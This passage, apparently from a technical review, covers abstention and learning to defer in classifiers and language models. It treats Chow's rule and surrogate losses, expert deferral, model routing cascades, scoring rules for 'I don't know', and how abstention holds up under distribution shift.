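Cortes and colleagues report that their method significantly improved on Bartlett and Wegkamp's hinge loss on five of seven datasets. One of the five, pima, has inconsistent figures. Rejecting 70% of cases and misclassifying 4.3% would give a loss of 0.218, but the paper prints 0.171. Without pima, four significant improvements remain. Abstaining on every case gives a loss of 0.25, and Bartlett and Wegkamp's hinge did worse than that on haberman. On liver, the new method abstained on almost every case.

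It is less clear that the shape of the rejection region explains the gains. On cod, the new method rejected far fewer cases and made fewer mistakes. When Cortes and colleagues adjusted the older method's threshold so that it also rejected 2.4%, it misclassified 18.6% of all cases, against 9.2% for the new one. Even a perfect choice of which 2.4% to reject would have lowered the older method's error only to about 16%. Most of the improvement on cod must therefore come from predicting labels more accurately. Learning to reject may have helped with that, since a classifier that need not fit the cases it can't classify well can fit the others better, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the other differences between the methods.

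### More than two classes

With k classes, Chow's rule names the most likely class if its probability is above 1 − d and otherwise abstains. Zhang, Wang and Qiao (2017), in *On Reject and Refine Options in Multicategory Classification*, carried the bent hinge over to this setting. Their classifier computes a score for each class and abstains when all the scores are close to zero. In the ideal case this happens when

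(1 − probability of the least likely class) < a × (1 − probability of the most likely class).

For two classes and a = (1 − d)/d, this is Chow's rule. For three or more classes it generally isn't, because the condition depends on the least likely class, which Chow's rule ignores. For example, with three classes, d = 0.2 and a = 4.5, the classifier abstains when the probabilities are 0.79, 0.105 and 0.105, as it should, but answers when they are 0.79, 0.21 and 0, although the chance of error is the same. Raising a to 8 removes all such mistakes but makes the classifier abstain at 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, where it should answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that these two values of a give the tightest possible bounds on Chow's rule for this d and three classes. They recommend trying both, and report that the choice made little difference in their numerical studies.

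Problems with three classes also allow a partial answer, which two-class problems do not. If two classes are hard to tell apart but the third is implausible, the classifier can return the two plausible labels as a set, which gives a doctor more information than a refusal.

Mao's doctoral dissertation, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), derives a different construction that reproduces Chow's rule for any number of classes by treating abstention as an extra label. The cost of a decision then equals, up to a constant, the ordinary error against the true label plus (1 − d) times the error against the label "abstain". Replacing both errors with a standard loss gives a surrogate that trains on every example twice, once with its true label and once with the label "abstain" at weight 1 − d.

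The logistic loss shows why this works. Its ideal output gives each real class its true probability divided by 2 − d, and gives "abstain" the value (1 − d)/(2 − d). So "abstain" has the highest value exactly when no class has a probability above 1 − d. Mao notes that earlier researchers had proposed surrogates of this form. These surrogates suit neural networks because they need only one extra output and a standard loss.

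The extra label does not remove the objection of Cortes and colleagues. Mao gives a two-class example in which one straight line separates the points where both labels are equally likely from those where the label is certain, and another line separates the two classes among the certain points. A linear classifier with a separate linear rejection function reproduces Chow's rule exactly here, but a classifier with three linear scores, one for each class and one for abstaining, cannot. The region where its abstain score is highest has the wrong shape. But separate rejection functions are harder to train when there are many classes. Mao proves that a natural extension of the two-class loss fails for many standard losses, including the multi-class exponential loss, and finds three for which it works, but concedes that all three may be difficult to optimise.

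### Guarantees for the functions a designer can actually use

Calibration says nothing about restricted families of functions. Mao's main theorems fill that gap by comparing a learned classifier with the best one in the designer's own family. For the extra-label method with the logistic loss, the excess risk relative to that family is at most

√(2(2 − d) × (excess surrogate risk relative to the family + gap)).

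The last term, the gap, arises because a single function usually cannot do as well on every input as the best member of the family for that input. The gap is the resulting difference in surrogate risk. It is zero when the family contains all functions, and it is never larger than the approximation error, so the bound can be tighter than one that uses the approximation error. More data does not shrink the gap. With d = 0.2, no gap and an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, the bound is 0.19, which is large in a problem where abstaining on everything gives a risk of 0.2.

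Mao also analyses training in two stages. The designer first trains an ordinary classifier, then keeps it fixed and learns only the "abstain" score, using a loss that rewards abstaining where the classifier is wrong and charges d for abstaining elsewhere. A change in d then requires retraining only the second stage, which matters when the classifier took days to train. Mao compared the methods on three sets of images, with three runs each:

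| Method | CIFAR-10 (d = 0.05) | CIFAR-100 (d = 0.15) | SVHN (d = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label, logistic loss | 4.48% | 10.40% | 1.61% |
| Extra label, generalised cross-entropy | 3.62% | 14.99% | 2.16% |
| Two stages | 3.22% | 9.54% | 0.93% |

The entries are average costs, and the two-stage method has the lowest on all three datasets. The generalised cross-entropy, a variant of the logistic loss, had an average cost of 14.99% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the 15% from abstaining on every image. Mao attributes this poor result to the number of classes, since the bound for this loss is about five times looser than the logistic one when there are 100 classes. But the number of classes can't fully explain the ranking, because the two losses finish in opposite orders on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which both have ten classes.

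### Fixing the abstention rate instead of the cost

All these methods need a value for d. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener took another approach, selective classification. They judged a classifier by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its error rate on those inputs. For example, a hospital that can recheck 20% of its scans would want the lowest error rate at 80% coverage.

If η is known, the two approaches give much the same rules, because Chow's rule has the lowest error rate for its rejection rate. They can still differ when many inputs are equally hard. In Chow's example with two overlapping classes, his rule rejects either all the ambiguous cases or none. To reject exactly 10% of cases, a classifier would have to choose arbitrarily among the ambiguous ones.

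Fixing the cost of abstaining and fixing the abstention rate differ more when the mix of cases changes. In the first section's example with three groups of inputs, Chow's rule abstained on the hardest 20% and made errors on 5% of its answers. Suppose the hard group doubles to 40% and the easiest group shrinks from 50% to 30%. If the cost d stays at 0.2, the classifier abstains on 40% of inputs and its error rate rises only to 6%. If it must keep abstaining on 20%, it has to answer half of the hard cases, and its error rate rises to 12%. A fixed cost therefore limits errors among the answers but lets the number of abstentions vary, while a fixed rate does the reverse.

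A fixed rejection rate is practical because setting it requires no labels. The designer can run the classifier on unlabelled inputs and choose the threshold that rejects the desired share. Smooth losses such as the logistic suit this better than the modified hinge, whose ideal score takes only three values and so cannot rank inputs with the same value. Cortes and colleagues expect that capping the rejection rate will require new algorithms for methods with a separate rejection function.

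In some work on selective classification, classifiers abstain for a different reason. As Cortes and colleagues describe it, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a strategy whose rejection rate diminishes under conditions similar to the Bernstein condition of the previous section. Such a classifier abstains because it was trained on too few examples, whereas a classifier following Chow's rule abstains because the input itself is ambiguous, which more training data will not change.

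## What does the theory say about AI systems that defer when uncertain?

With a reject option, every abstention carries the same loss, whoever handles the case afterwards. In practice, a rejected case usually goes to somebody who can also be wrong. The medical example in the first section set the loss for a referral at d = 0.2 and assumed that the specialist never errs. If the specialist misdiagnoses 5% of the patients referred, the expected loss from a referral is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

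Learning to defer replaces the fixed d with the expert's chance of error on the given input plus a loss for asking. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of error on a scan, and asking an expert adds a loss of 0.02, where an error has a loss of 1. If the expert errs on 5% of such scans, deferring has an expected loss of 0.07, so the system should defer. If the expert errs on 20% of them, deferring has an expected loss of 0.22, so the system should answer, even though the model's chance of error is the same. A reject option with d = 0.1 abstains in both cases, which raises the expected loss from 0.15 to 0.22 in the second.

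### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the first calibrated loss for deferral with more than two classes. Their method learns from inputs, their correct labels and the expert's answers. If there is no added penalty for asking the expert, the optimal rule defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most likely label. If deferring always carries the same total penalty, the problem becomes classification with a reject option.

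The classifier outputs a probability for each label and one more for "defer". For an example with true label y, the loss is

−log(output for y) − e × log(output for "defer"),

where e is 1 if the expert was right on that example and 0 otherwise. The extra-label loss of the previous section has the same form, with the constant 1 − d in place of e. If the expert is right with probability q on an input, the ideal output for each label is its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the ideal output for "defer" is q/(1 + q). Take an input whose likeliest label has probability 0.85. With q = 0.95 the outputs are 0.44 for that label and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. With q = 0.8 they are 0.47 and 0.44, so it answers.

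A designer could also train the classifier on its own, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare it with the classifier's. This also gives the optimal rule if the estimates are exact, but Mozannar and Sontag construct a case where it fails for linear classifiers. The population has two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly, but no linear classifier can. A classifier trained on everybody fits neither group. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

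They give chest X-rays as a motivating example, since a model could triage the images and leave some to radiologists, who may know things about the patient that the images don't show. However, their X-ray experiments used synthetic experts. Such experiments can test whether the method adapts to an expert with given strengths, but not how well clinicians do with the cases a model defers to them.

Training is harder when there are several experts to defer to. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the loss above gets one term per expert, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, which counts Bartlett and Wegkamp among the forerunners of this work. The ideal outputs are the true probabilities divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. Suppose the likeliest label has probability 0.95 and each expert is right 90% of the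 time. With one expert, the ideal output is 0.50 for the label and 0.47 for the expert. With ten identical experts, it is 0.095 for the label and 0.090 for each expert. The correct decision is the same, but the classifier has to learn a much smaller difference. Training also gives more weight to examples that many experts get right. If six of eight experts are right on an example, it counts seven times as much as in ordinary training, although such examples tend to be easy. Calibration doesn't rule out either problem. Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate output, and report that theirs was the only method in their comparison to beat a standalone classifier on every real dataset.

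### Routing questions among language models

The expert can also be another model. Liu and colleagues consider T classifiers, ordered by increasing cost, that choose among K possible answers. A "flat" router picks one classifier based only on the question. A "cascade" starts with the lowest-cost classifier and decides at each stage whether to accept the current classifier's answer or move to the next one. Their surrogate loss adds up each classifier's hinge loss and cost, weighted by the probability that the router chooses it.

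Liu and colleagues' guarantee is linear, like Theorem 2 of the 2008 paper. For T classifiers and K possible answers, its constant is T(K − 1) for the flat router and 2^(T−1) × (K − 1) for the cascade. With five answers, three classifiers give constants of 12 for the flat router and 16 for the cascade, while ten classifiers give 40 and 2,048. Liu and colleagues prove that no smaller constant works for every cascade, though the worst case requires a router that is undecided at every stage. If the router is fully decisive at every stage, the constant falls to K − 1.

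They tested a cascade on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, using three Qwen language models with 1.5, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The language models stayed fixed, and small networks learned to pick an option from numerical summaries of the question and the model's reply. The penalties for using the three models were 0, 0.05 and 0.06, and they added up along the cascade.

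| Method | Error rate | Average cost of models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, joint training | 16.3% | 0.034 | 0.197 |
| Logistic loss, joint training | 18.7% | 0.033 | 0.220 |
| TREACLE (trains the router only) | 19.5% | 0.033 | 0.228 |
| FrugalGPT (trains the router only) | 22.0% | 0.035 | 0.255 |

The hinge loss did best, but its lead in accuracy over the logistic loss is only about 30 of some 1,200 test questions. Sending every question to the classifier built on the 32-billion-parameter model might have beaten all four methods. That classifier was right 91% of the time in another experiment with the same models and questions, and if it does equally well here, this policy would cost about 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. The minimiser of a calibrated loss would do at least as well, so any shortfall must come from limited data, the choice of networks or the optimisation.

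Results on school mathematics problems were also mixed. At the lowest costs, the flat router sent 9% of the questions to the smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters. The classifier built on that model got 66% of those right, compared with 49% of all questions, so the router had found easier ones. The cascade's first stage did not find easier questions, since the smallest model's accuracy on the ones it kept stayed within four percentage points of its overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues also point out that their theory requires knowing each model's cost in advance, which is a problem when the cost depends on the length of an answer not yet written.

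### Grading "I don't know"

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

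They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). To see how this relates to Chow's rule, subtract each score from 1 and multiply the result by 1 − t. A correct answer then costs 0, an abstention 1 − t and a wrong answer 1. So this is the reject option with d = 1 − t, and the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty t/(1 − t) equals (1 − d)/d, which is the slope a of the modified hinge loss. The 2008 loss and the 2025 scoring rule offer the same bet: win 1 if right, lose a if wrong. (For t = 0.75 Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

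Other researchers use the same rule on different scales. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses a version where abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns none. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) has a version that awards 1 − t for a correct answer and deducts t for a wrong one. With t = 0.75 the scores are:

| | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
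| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Moon | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Chow's costs, d = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

With two labels there was no point in setting d above 1/2, but the best guess at an open question can be right far less than half the time. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so even d = 0.9, which means answering only when more than 10% sure, leads to many abstentions. At d = 1 an abstention is penalized as much as a mistake, which is how the nine benchmarks score. The modified hinge loss can't be used for d above 1/2, because its slope a would drop below 1 and the loss would no longer be convex.

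### Do language models abstain at the right price?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Their index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones, so it corresponds to d = 1/2. In 2025 the best model scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Scores have since risen a great deal. On the harder current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 46 although it gives the most correct answers. From the published figures one can work out roughly how often each model is wrong, and what the same answers would cost at other prices:

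| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Cost at d = 1 | Cost at d = 0.5 | Cost at d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Which model is better depends on d, the loss for abstaining. If abstaining carries the same loss as an error, Claude Fable 5.1 is better. At d = 0.25, it does hardly better than a system that declines every question, which would have an average loss of exactly 0.25. This comparison holds the answers fixed, though, and a model given the value of d might abstain more often.

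According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B abstains more as its internal confidence falls, but without a threshold in its instructions it tends to keep answering until its confidence drops to about 39%. This corresponds to Chow's rule with an implicit d of about 0.61, which is more suitable for a quiz than for medical decisions.

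Moon tested whether stating the threshold t changes how often models abstain, using 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters and 1,000 short factual questions. At t = 0.75, adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% on the 500 questions used for this comparison. The threshold had much less effect than this wording. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by only −0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher threshold even lowered abstention, by 5.5 points.

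A model that fails this test may not know how likely it is to be right, or it may know but fail to compare that probability with t. Moon separated the two by telling the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037, so they failed to make the comparison even when given the probability. Larger models do better at this. Moon reports that in a later study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a system that always abstains.

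A designer can have ordinary code make the comparison instead of the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used labelled questions to convert the probability it gave to "yes" into an estimated chance of being right. Code then compared that estimate with t, so raising t could never lead to more answers. With labels from the same set of questions, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9.

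### When the cases change

Theorem 2 and the similar bounds for routing limit the average excess risk over the distribution that supplied the training data. A low average can hide very bad results for a small group. Suppose a classifier has an excess risk of 0.02, all from 4% of patients, each with an expected loss 0.5 above the minimum. If that group later makes up 20% of patients, the excess risk rises to 0.10 with no change in the classifier. Someone who wants to mislead the system could raise it to 0.5 by submitting only inputs of this kind.

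In that example the probabilities for each patient stay the same, so Chow's rule is still optimal and only the learned approximation does worse. If a new disease changes the probabilities for a given scan, the old η(x) is wrong, and even a classifier that learned it perfectly will abstain on the wrong patients.

Moon's experiment shows that a confidence estimate can become less reliable when the cases change. Moon used one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, to convert the models' self-assessments into confidence estimates, then applied the same conversion to another set, PopQA. On PopQA, the external threshold at t = 0.75 did worse than simply telling the model that it could abstain. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so the shift was mild compared with, say, moving a diagnostic system to a hospital with different scanners and patients.

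The usual remedy is to collect labelled cases from the new population and recalibrate the model's estimates to match them. This can fix an overconfident model. If the model assigns 95% confidence to cases it gets right 70% of the time, correcting the estimate to 70% makes it abstain at d = 0.2 and reduces the expected loss on those cases from 0.3 to 0.2. But someone first has to notice the shift and label new cases. Recalibration also corrects confidence only on average. If the model assigns the same 95% to easy cases and to cases from a group it handles badly, adjusting that number won't separate them.

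Another remedy is to detect unsuitable inputs separately. The clearest evidence concerns questions with no correct answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the owner hasn't mentioned it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. They found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models abstain 24% less often on average when they should have. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a model can get worse at recognising problems it can't solve even as its problem-solving improves.

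In principle, Chow's rule covers unanswerable questions with a single threshold, because no definite answer to them can be right, but in practice the confidence score misses many of them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compares one threshold on confidence with two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. Both methods had to keep the rate of answers to unanswerable questions below 15% and the rate of wrong answers below 50%. For a model with eight billion parameters, the two thresholds retained 75% of the correct answers and the single threshold retained 31%. This result supports separate detection of unfamiliar inputs only by analogy, because an unfamiliar scan does have a correct label.

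When a system can defer, the expert may change too. In the opening example, the system deferred because the expert erred on 5% of such scans. If fatigue raises that to 14%, the expected loss from deferring is 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the model, so the model should answer. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, point out that clinicians work in shifts and tire, while standard methods assume a fixed group of experts. Their algorithm keeps learning during use, and its guarantee allows the inputs, the available experts and the experts' reliability to change in almost any way over time. Over T cases, its average shortfall per case relative to the best fixed linear rule in hindsight shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases.

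This guarantee is relative to the best fixed rule, which may itself be poor if conditions change a lot. The algorithm also needs feedback after each case on whether the answer it gave, or the expert it chose, was right, and in medicine that can take months. Because it gets feedback only on the option it picks, it must sometimes choose at random among all the labels and available experts, which in a clinic would mean giving some patients a random diagnosis.
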